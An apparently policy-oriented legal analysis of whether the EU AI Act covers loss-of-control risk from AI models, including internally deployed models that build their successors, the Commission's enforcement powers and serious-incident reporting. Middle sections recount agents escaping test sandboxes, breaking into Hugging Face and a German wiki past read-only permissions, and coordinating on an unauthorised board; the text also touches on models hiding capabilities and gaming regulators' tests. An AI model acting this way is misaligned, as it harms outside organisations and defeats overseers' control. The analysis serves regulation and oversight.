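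Samwald and colleagues state in the chapter's objectives that a signatory's adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence that it complies with the Act. They also require the Framework and the evaluations to match the state of the art, which they define as going beyond best practice. If one company finds a better way to detect models that hide their abilities, its competitors should not be able to keep using the old test. This standard constrains a company's methods much more firmly than the amount of risk it accepts.

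Fixed limits in the Code would quickly become outdated, which is a good reason to leave them out. The Code's chairs warned of this problem with the compute threshold in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A fixed score on a test of AI research could also become obsolete, and companies might train their models to stay just below it.

But this is a reason to update thresholds often, and the company that wants to release the model does not have to write them. The Commission could publish minimum tiers and revise them every year. The chairs asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The Commission has said it will consider formal updates at least every two years, and that it would consider rapid guidance or a rapid update to the Code if there were an imminent threat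 of large-scale irreversible harm. The signatories would have to agree to a rapid update, which is a serious weakness in an emergency, although the Commission can issue guidance on the Act without their agreement.

When companies set the criteria, the regulator must also be able to recognise a bad justification. In 2025 the chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that nobody there was responsible for following frontier AI developments and working out what they meant for the Office.

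### Who has signed, and what must the others do?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Some of them may not follow the safety chapter, which is optional for companies that neither develop systemic-risk models nor intend to, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

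Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. It said it supported promoting AI safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign, Bertuzzi reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). In September 2026, neither Meta nor DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese developers, was on the list of signatories.

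Companies have practical reasons to sign the Code. Bertuzzi reported that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Companies that decline also give up the legal certainty the Code offers, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

A company that does not sign still has all four duties in Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain why they are adequate. Once a harmonised European standard exists, companies can follow it instead and will be legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

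Companies that signed the Code have agreed that loss of control is a systemic risk and promised not to proceed if that risk is unacceptable. Companies that refused to sign have made no such commitments under the Code. Article 55 requires them to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, but doesn't expressly require them to stop development when mitigation falls short. The Commission could argue that an adequate alternative to the Code must include an equivalent promise, but it would have to rely on the general wording of Article 55 and on Recital 110. The recital therefore matters most for companies that didn't sign.

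### The misuse and escape cases for a released model

In the misuse case, a criminal group uses a released model to attack a hospital. If the model has systemic risk and its provider has signed the chapter, the provider must already have assessed cyber offence, one of the four specified risks. The provider's testers should have been at least as skilled at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in its scenarios. The safeguards should also withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around them.

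The attack alone would not prove a breach, because the Code requires providers to keep risk acceptable, not to eliminate it. The risk it specifies also concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, so a small intrusion might not qualify. But the Code's definition of that risk includes significantly lowering the barriers to entry for attackers. If the group had little skill of its own and the model carried out most of the attack, the provider would have to explain why it had considered that risk acceptable.

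In the escape case, a customer's agent breaks into another company's servers against its instructions. A signatory must have considered loss of control before releasing the model and must have tested it with the kind of tools it was likely to have. These duties apply whether the customer uses the agent for recruitment or for programming, unlike the provider's duties under the risk tiers, which depend on the agent's intended purpose.

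One break-in may be too small to count as a systemic risk, but the tendency behind it could qualify if thousands of customers run agents on the same model. If the incident materially undermines the provider's reasons for accepting the risk, the provider must update its Model Report and carry out a full new assessment (Measures 1.2 and 7.6). Near misses can also trigger these requirements, so the provider cannot ignore an attempted break-in just because the other company's defences stopped it.

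What the provider can learn about the incident and do about it depends on who runs the agent. If the provider sells the agent, Measure 3.5 requires it to monitor the model as part of that product. If a customer built the agent, the provider may know little about how it works. If the provider released the weights for download, it can stop distributing the model and warn its users, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded.

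## Does the AI Act cover models used only inside the company that built them?

A company that uses a model to develop its successor may never sell the original model. It could keep that model for its own engineers and release only the successor, or release neither. The duties in Article 55 apply to companies that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, so whether this company has to assess the risk of losing control depends on whether private use can count as placing a model on the market.

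Companies use models internally before they sell them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a chapter of a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The chapter also cites METR, which evaluates AI models and found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research. An internal system may also be able to change experimental code and launch training runs, which no customer's chatbot can do.

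The Act does not expressly say whether it covers internal deployment. Pistillo argues that it covers most internal deployment but calls the question open. Kwon and Casper also lean toward coverage but note that nobody has tested the key boundaries. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts a model because it stays in-house. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, has said that the rules cover the life cycle of models, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Her statement does not settle when the rules start to apply to a private model.

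### From a system in use to a model on the market

The Act's wording is broader for AI systems than for models, so the case for coverage begins with systems. Under Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act*, the Act applies to providers that put AI systems into service in the Union, wherever they are based. Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use, either to a deployer or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. A company that builds a coding agent and gives it to its engineers in Paris therefore seems to put the agent into service, even if no customer sees it.

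Pistillo argues that if the provider meant a system for internal use, that is its intended purpose, even if it has no instructions or sales material. This seems right, because otherwise a company could avoid the Act by not producing those documents.

Two other provisions could bring an internal system under the Act. Article 2(1)(b) covers deployers located in the Union, and a deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority for more than personal purposes. Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the Union if the system's output is used inside it. Pistillo's example is a company that runs a research system outside the Union and shares the results with its staff in Europe, who use them.

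However, covering the system imposes almost no duties on its provider and users, because an agent that writes training code is in the minimal-risk tier. The model's provider has the duty to assess loss of control, but Article 2(1)(a) applies to models only when a provider places them on the market.

Pistillo suggests two ways around this. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly. Under the Act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for use or distribution as part of "a commercial activity", even free of charge. An EU regulation on deforestation counts use in a trader's own business as commercial activity, so by analogy a company could supply a model to itself. Pistillo has doubts about this reading because it leaves very little difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and legislators who used two terms presumably meant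 two things.

The second way, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on Recital 97. When a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". To do AI research, a model needs software that lets it read the company's code, run experiments and use computing power, so almost any model that builds its successor will be part of a system. If the company gives that system to staff in the EU, the company is putting it into service. The model then counts as placed on the market, and the Article 55 duties apply if the model has systemic risk.

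Pistillo also argues that the opposite result would be odd, because the Act would cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on more capable and dangerous ones. This argument is less convincing than it looks, because a company can accept that the Act covers both kinds of system and still deny that it has any obligations for the model inside.

The argument's weak point is that it depends on Recital 97. None of the articles says that a model built into a working system counts as placed on the market. Pistillo cites a long line of cases to show that another recital cannot override an article, and a company could use the same cases against Recital 97. It would argue that private use is not supply on a market, whatever the recital adds. The Commission would have to persuade the Court that the definition is vague enough for the recital to clarify it.

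### Purely internal processes

Recital 97 also contains the most obvious argument against coverage. Under the recital, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises staff meeting minutes would probably be exempt.

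A model used to build a commercial successor is a harder case. The company could argue that the model is not essential, since engineers wrote training code without it for years. The Commission could reply that if the model now does most of the work, the company could not offer the product in its present form without the model. That argument gets stronger as the company automates more of its research. It would be weakest if the company had no plans to sell the successor, because the internal work would then not be essential to any product.

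The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply much the same test. According to the Commission's FAQ, market placement includes using a model for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Pistillo quotes the guidelines' example of a model "used for internal processes" to support the broad reading, but leaves out this condition. The guidelines therefore treat some internal use, but not all, as market placement, bringing it under the Act. They are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

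The Commission could also cite another sentence in Recital 97, which says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations because of their potentially serious negative effects. If a court read this literally, the exception for internal processes would cover only less capable models, and rarely one able to build its successor. The company's best answer would be that "relevant" obligations are those that already apply under the articles, so the sentence cannot create new ones.

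### Is commercial AI research "scientific research"?

Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company specifically develops and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Even if automated AI research counts as research, a general-purpose model that does it would not qualify if it also drafts contracts for the legal department or if the company later sells it. Recital 25 confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act even when people use them for research.

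Recital 25 also mentions "product-oriented" research separately from scientific research. Product-oriented work on a system is outside the Act only until the system enters service or reaches the market. If building the next commercial model is product-oriented, Article 2(6) does not exempt an internal model used to build it.

The Act defines neither scientific research nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research is done in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve a substance, and can extend to full-scale production. In AI, training a small model with a hidden flaw to see whether safety training removes it would be scientific research, while making more efficient use of the company's chips would be product-oriented.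 Kwon and Casper also conclude that using AI to speed up commercial model development should not qualify as scientific research.

The comparison with chemicals has limits. As Pistillo acknowledges, the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still scientific, so scale may be a poor test of whether work counts as scientific research. In EU data protection law, scientific research has a broad meaning that includes technological development and privately funded work. A model's purpose can also be unclear. For example, an internal model might discover a training method of general scientific interest, which the company publishes and then uses in its next product.

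The most difficult case is a company that trains and uses a model only for AI research and never sells it. The model has a single purpose, so the exclusion depends entirely on whether that research is "scientific". If the model's job is to produce better commercial models, the Act would still cover it under Pistillo's reading. A laboratory that had no products and claimed to pursue knowledge for its own sake would have a better case for exclusion, although people could lose control of its model just as easily.

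Stakeholders have asked the Commission for clearer guidance on the research exemptions, including for pre-clinical research and product development, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Guidance written for drug companies might not help much in deciding whether the exemptions cover a model that trains other models.

### When does development end?

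Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a system or model before it enters service or reaches the market. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending once anyone deploys the model, even inside the company. On this reading, it covers the work people do on the model before then, but not the work the model does afterwards.

In the self-improvement case, each experiment both uses the old model and helps develop the new one. The company could describe all of this work as development of the successor and claim the exemption for it. On Pistillo's reading, Article 2(8) would exempt the successor's development but not the old model's use. This reading fits the text better, because the exemption ends when a system enters service, and a system the engineers rely on every day is in service. But the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, a short summary of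 the Act, describes the exemption as covering work before a system or model is "released on the market". A company could cite that phrase to argue that the exemption lasts until public release.

It may also be hard to say when a model used internally is first put into service. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Opus 4.6, which says that the company deployed several snapshots for "provisional internal use and evaluation" during late-stage training and that a growing number of staff used them. The same snapshots were therefore being tested and, arguably, deployed. Since the Act defines putting into service by "first use", a regulator could choose an early date, though the company would probably prefer the date it finished training.

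Article 3(63) is a more serious problem for the Commission. Its definition of general-purpose AI models leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and the research does not have to be scientific. A model used only for AI research inside the company might therefore not be a general-purpose AI model under the Act, however capable it is.

Pistillo again relies on Recital 97, arguing that once the company puts the model into use inside a system, the model counts as placed on the market and is no longer in the period that Article 3(63) excludes. The recital also limits the exclusion to models used solely for research, development and prototyping. However, this argument uses a recital, which is not binding, to determine when an exclusion in a binding article ends. The article's wording probably favors the company, but the exclusion's purpose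 favors the Commission, since it looks designed for prototypes and not for a model that does most of a company's research for a year.

### Models on their way to release

The rules are clearer when a company intends to release a model in the EU. Pistillo separates the duties that apply to such a model before its release from the dispute over models that never leave the company. The Code of Practice covers the entire model lifecycle, including development before release. In Measure 4.2, signatories promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. This promise also covers their own use of the model, because the Code's glossary includes that in its definition of "use".

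But the Code explains how to comply with the Act and cannot extend it. As Kwon and Casper point out, the Code applies only to models that the Act covers. A signatory could therefore say that it has broken no promise, because the Code never applied to its purely internal model.

Suppose a company finishes training two equally capable models in December. It plans to sell one in the EU in June and keep the other for its engineers. Until June, the same engineers use both to write the same kind of training code. The company must assess the first model for loss of control during those months, but whether it must assess the second depends on the arguments above. A company that has not yet decided whether to sell a model therefore has a reason to delay the decision.

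Renaming a model for internal use may not exempt it from the AI Act. The Commission treats versions that come from the same large pre-training run as one model, so an unrestricted internal version of a model already on sale in the EU is probably covered. Coverage is least certain for a model from a new pre-training run, which is likely to be the company's most capable.

### Continuous change and missing reports

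Kwon and Casper compared EU and US rules on internal deployment and found three gaps. The scope of the rules is often unclear, assessments done at fixed times miss later changes in systems that change continuously, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist. Even if the Act covers an internal model, the last two gaps would make the Act hard to enforce.

A company can change an internal model more freely than a product, which has versions and customers who complain if it changes every day. Engineers can fine-tune the internal model on the company's code, connect it to other models, or split it into several variants. The Code handles such changes better than a yearly review would, because it ties reassessment to events such as an increase in computation or access to new tools. But Kwon and Casper found that the provider decides whether a change is material enough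 to require reassessment.

If a company fine-tunes its research agent 40 times, and each round makes the agent 2% faster at research tasks, the agent ends up more than twice as fast. The company might call each round immaterial. The AI Office could answer that the Code's test is whether changes have "materially undermined" the earlier justification for accepting the risk, which suggests comparing the agent with the version the company last assessed, not with the previous week's. But the AI Office would not know about the 40 changes unless somebody told it.

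Kwon and Casper also note that a company must submit the detailed Model Report, which includes evaluation results and describes the model's capabilities, only when it places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document the AI Office receives is the company's general Safety and Security Framework. The framework might describe how the company tests for automated AI research without revealing that one of its models now does most of the research.

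This finding is hard to reconcile with another part of their paper. Kwon and Casper accept that Recital 97 would bring most internal models under the Act by treating them as placed on the market. If so, putting a model into service internally should also make its Model Report due. But a company that rejects the Recital 97 argument will not send the report, and the AI Office may not know to ask for it.

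The Commission does have ways to learn more. Article 91 lets it require providers of general-purpose models to hand over documents and other information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It has also opened a whistleblower tool, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The Code requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, so a report could reach the AI Office before any release. But Kwon and Casper observe that regulators have to know what to request and from whom, and that incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong. They contrast this with US nuclear power, where inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data in real time.

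### Dublin and San Francisco

Suppose a Californian company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold for systemic risk. It builds the model into a research agent that does most of the work of developing its successor, and no customer has access to either model.

In the first version, 30 engineers in Dublin use the agent alongside their colleagues in San Francisco. The company has supplied the system for its own use in the Union, so it has put the system into service there. If the courts follow Recital 97, the model counts as placed on the market, and the company must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risk of losing control, and secure the model. These duties apply to the model as a whole, so the company would struggle to limit its assessment to what the agent does in Dublin. It could still rely on Article 3(63) or the exception for internal processes, but the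 Commission would have a reasonable case that the duties apply.

In the second version, only staff in San Francisco use the agent, and it runs on American servers. The agent is therefore not used in the Union and has no deployer there. Pistillo leaves open how courts will interpret "in the Union", which could matter if, for example, the agent ran some of its experiments in a Finnish data centre. Without such a connection to the Union, the main argument for coverage fails.

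If the San Francisco staff sent the agent's results to colleagues in Dublin, Article 2(1)(c) might apply. But that provision covers systems, not models, and this system is in the minimal-risk tier. Under Recital 97, the model would count as placed on the market only if the company had made the system available on the market or put it into service. Under Article 3(11), a system supplied for the company's own use is put into service only if that use is in the Union. Emailing the system's output to Dublin does not clearly meet that condition.

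The Commission might have a stronger case under its own guidelines if the company later sells the successor in Europe. It could argue that the old model was essential for providing a product to European customers. This would cover every laboratory that sells in the EU, wherever its engineers work. But a court would have to accept that there was a "first making available" on the Union market of a model that nobody in the Union had used, and it might refuse.

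| | Staff in Dublin use the agent | Only staff in San Francisco use it |
|---|---|---|
| Own use in the Union | Yes | No |
| Old model counts as placed on the market | Probably, if courts follow Recital 97 | Only if it is essential to a product sold in the EU, and even then doubtful |
| Duty to assess loss of control of the old model | Probable | Unlikely |
| Duties for the successor | Apply if the company plans to sell it in the EU | Apply if the company plans to sell it in the EU |

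The company can move from the first version to the second by withdrawing the Dublin engineers' access. That would inconvenience 30 people but would not change the model, its work or the danger. If the agent escaped, it could reach a European hospital's network as easily from San Francisco as from Dublin.

If the company intends to sell the successor in the EU, the Act has some indirect influence on the old model in both versions. Article 55 includes risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code requires signatories to check training data for tampering. A signatory would therefore have to consider whether the old model could have sabotaged the successor or passed on its own misalignment, but not necessarily whether the old model might escape in the meantime. If the company keeps both models in San Francisco and sells neither, the Act probably imposes no duties on it for either.

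## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about EU enforcement?

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. In the weeks before, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing without being told to. OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the attack it disclosed, so the first cases under the new powers depend on how far the AI Act applies before a model reaches the market.

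### Three escapes

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models, running as agents, could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, but they found a flaw that let them reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information about the test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* describes this as a search for the answers, but METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the scoring worked. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

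Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. A configuration mistake had left supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July.

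The earliest of the three cases became public last. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki for software developers. The Brussels Times reported that the agents had permission only to read the site, but got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to gather tips for their task. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that the site was dormant, the agents used it for two months, and outside researchers discovered them. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it a case of misalignment. Nobody has shown that it caused measurable harm.

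### From questions to fines

Providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could only deal with them informally. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers, backed by fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request technical documentation, model reports and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

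Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so if the provider's answers are insufficient or independent scientists raise an alert. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the evaluators' access can include the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would track the evaluators' work. This should make it harder for a company to learn which tests the Commission uses and train its next model to pass them.

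Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider and, if the provider offers commitments, make them legally binding. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, it must find on first examination that the provider has broken the Act and that there is a risk of serious damage.

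Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring a request or refusing access to a model. Mondaq lists the 3% maximum for both of these and the lower one for misleading authorities about an AI system, so Christoph may have confused the two penalties. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

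The most severe measures may not be the most useful against loss of control. Recalling a model from the market does not stop its developer from running it internally, and in the Hugging Face case the model mainly responsible had not been released. An order to improve the sandbox, or to monitor tests as they run, would have done more. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted by Help Net Security, expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year of enforcement.

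The AI Office can also inspect a company's premises and interview its staff, but Mondaq describes these powers only for AI systems, such as an agent whose developer also built the underlying model. An inspection would still require a suspected breach of the rules for AI systems, and few of those rules apply to a coding agent in the minimal-risk tier.

### Sixty scientists and a small office

In June 2026, the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help enforce the Act (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. The experts serve two-year terms, advise the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models, and can alert it to systemic risks.

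An alert needs a simple majority of the scientific panel. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert can prompt the Commission to designate a model below the compute threshold, and it also allows the Commission to request information, evaluate the model and order measures.

The panel's expertise matters more because the AI Office has few staff of its own. The Next Web reported that the unit holding the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect, about a third of the number the Code's chairs had recommended for the safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

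On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, how well people can still monitor models, and recursive self-improvement. The European Commission has not published an alert from the meeting on the panel's page. But the agenda suggests that it regards self-improvement as relevant to enforcing the Act, even though Article 55 does not mention it.

### What the Commission has asked for

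The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, in two separate sets. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and asked about those summaries and about copyright. That set did not concern loss of control, so the number of companies is little evidence of how widely the Commission is investigating safety.

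The safety requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models, but the Commission did not name them. The requests covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, later told the scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

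*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in mid-October that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, writes that both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

In an interview reported by ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents had happened, which ones had taken place in Europe and which models were involved. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the questions about the breaches to October. Either way, the Commission was still trying to establish basic facts more than three months after the companies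 had first told it about the break-ins.

In early December, Bloomberg cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies to its requests. As of that report, the Commission had announced no evaluation, corrective measure or fine in these cases.

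This is not unusually slow. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases under it led to a fine in the first year. However, an AI developer may replace the model under investigation within a few months, while a platform's moderation system changes little in that time.

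The Commission has so far concentrated on two companies that signed the Code and reported their incidents. That is understandable, since it knows most about those cases, but it gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching old test records. A competitor that did not search would have had nothing to report and might have received fewer questions. Virkkunen told ECO that incidents had occurred at other companies too, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that she named Google DeepMind and Meta in her speech to the panel. If the Commission asks them for the same records, companies will have much less reason to avoid searching.

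### Does an escape end the exemption for testing?

The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins happened during tests, and Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts testing before a model enters service or reaches the market. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* concludes that the attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. Punto Informatico reports that other legal experts also believe the Act covers only models already on the market.

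A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico accepts that the rules do not apply during testing. But the official says that they start to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face.

Article 2(8) gives the official's view little support. The exemption depends on whether someone has put the model into service or on the market, not on which computer it is running on, and when an agent escapes, nobody has supplied it to anyone. An effect on the EU market is part of the Act's definition of systemic risk, which helps determine what a provider must assess once the Act applies, but such an effect does not itself bring a model under the Act. The official's view does make practical sense, because an exemption for experiments is easier to justify when their effects stay in the laboratory, and outsiders suffer the same damage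 whether or not the agent was under test.

Even if a court accepted the official's reading, it would also do little to prevent escapes. If the Act starts to apply only when an agent escapes, the developer has no duty under it to assess that risk beforehand. The Commission could demand a report and corrective measures, but it would struggle to fine the company for a badly designed test. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but that would be a breach only if the Act already applied before the agents escaped.

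The Commission has other arguments for applying the Act earlier. Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions. An agent attacking a real company's servers is certainly operating under such conditions. The agent's developer could reply that it never chose to test anything there, and that the phrase describes planned trials.

A stronger argument would rely on which models took part. Tech Policy Press reports that two OpenAI models powered the attack on Hugging Face. Under the Commission's rule on shared pre-training runs, if either was a version of a product already on sale in the EU, OpenAI had duties before the test began. Even if the unreleased research model is exempt, the other may not be. The answer to the Commission's question about which models were involved could therefore affect whether OpenAI had those duties.

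The companies might also defend themselves on timing. All three incidents began before 2 August, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The Commission has five years from the conduct to fine a provider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, but this does not settle whether it can fine a provider for conduct from before it had that power. It would have a stronger case against failures that continued after 2 August, such as an incomplete report or a sandbox that the company never fixed.

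The Commission has a lot at stake in this dispute. When it announced the start of enforcement, it told the public that the rules address risks from "AI acting outside human control" (text reproduced in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). If a court decided that the rules do not cover an escape from a test, they would not apply to the incidents that brought this danger to public attention.

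### What counts as a serious incident?

If the Act applies, Article 55 requires the provider to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

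- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

All four are kinds of harm. Suppose two copies of an agent ignore the same instruction and break out of the same sandbox. One reaches a hospital and disables its equipment, while the other reaches an abandoned web forum. The developer has the same problem to fix in both cases, but only the hospital attack is clearly a serious incident. This definition works well for product accidents but poorly for loss of control, because a warning is most useful before an agent has caused serious harm.

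Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters disagrees with the first claim. The definition makes their position plausible. A break-in at a company's production systems could count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of fundamental-rights law if it exposed personal data. DLA Piper observes that many of the definition's terms are undefined or vague, so neither reading is certain. A break-in at a less important system that caused no damage would be much harder to fit into any of the definition's four categories.

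The Code sets fixed reporting deadlines for signatories, while the Act requires only that they report without undue delay. The Next Web cites five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The table applies the definition and these deadlines to four versions of the escape case, assuming the model is on the EU market and its provider has signed the Code.

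| What the escaped agent does | Is it a serious incident under the Act? | Deadline under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Disables hospital equipment and seriously injures a patient | Yes | 15 days for the injury, or five if the break-in counts as a cybersecurity breach |
| Breaks into a company's servers and copies its files | Perhaps, depending on the files and the damage | Probably five days |
| Posts on a website that it has permission only to read | Probably not | None that clearly applies |
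| Leaves its sandbox, but staff stop it before it reaches anyone | No | None that clearly applies |

The German wiki incident is a real example of the third row. OpenAI still filed a report on it, which suggests that signatories may report incidents even when they aren't clearly required to. The Commission would not say when it received the report. The Next Web notes that OpenAI's leadership had known about the incident for weeks before the company said anything publicly, but the report could only have been late if the Act required one.

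A harmless escape could still count as a near miss that requires a signatory to reassess its model. But the signatory decides whether the near miss was important enough, and the AI Office may hear about it only afterwards.

Legislators could solve much of this by defining some incidents by the agent's behaviour, such as requiring a short report whenever an agent enters an outside system without permission, whatever damage it does. But agents could break small rules thousands of times a day, and the AI Office would then receive more trivial reports than 36 people could read. A threshold based on how many agents took part, or how long they went unnoticed, would have covered the wiki incident without requiring a report every time an agent opens the wrong web page.

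When an incident involves several agents, its cause can also be harder to identify. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the Commission's draft guidance on reporting incidents with high-risk systems for assuming that a single system causes each incident. Its example is pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another and raised prices without explicit coordination. In the Hugging Face case, all the agents belonged to OpenAI, so it was at least clear who should report. If agents from three companies had passed information to one another on a public website, each company might have seen only its own small and apparently harmless part.

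### Reporting depends on someone noticing

Deadlines do not help if a provider does not know that its agents have escaped. Hugging Face disclosed the attack against it before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, outside researchers found the wiki, and Anthropic discovered its breaches only when it reviewed its records. Virkkunen told ECO that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

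One common way to monitor agents is to read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Küsters doubts that this offers much practical protection, because a company that can spot a problem in one agent's record may still be unable to raise an alarm in time across millions of records. The company could therefore have evidence of an escape in its files for months without anyone reading it.

The Commission can also learn of an escape in other ways. Employees and contractors can use its whistleblower tool to report and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Companies that build products on someone else's model can formally complain that the model's provider has broken its duties. The public complaints tool doesn't cover those duties, according to Help Net Security. If an agent broke into a hospital's network, the hospital could write to the AI Office, but it would have no formal right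 to complain under Article 55 unless it also built AI systems on that provider's model.

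## How do California, New York and Illinois address loss of control?

California, New York and Illinois regulate a company once it starts training a large enough model, even if it never sells the model. This avoids the EU's dispute over when a model reaches the market. All three states name a model that evades its developer's control as a possible cause of catastrophe. But their laws mainly require the company to publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain incidents. The company decides how much risk is acceptable.

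### Who has to comply?

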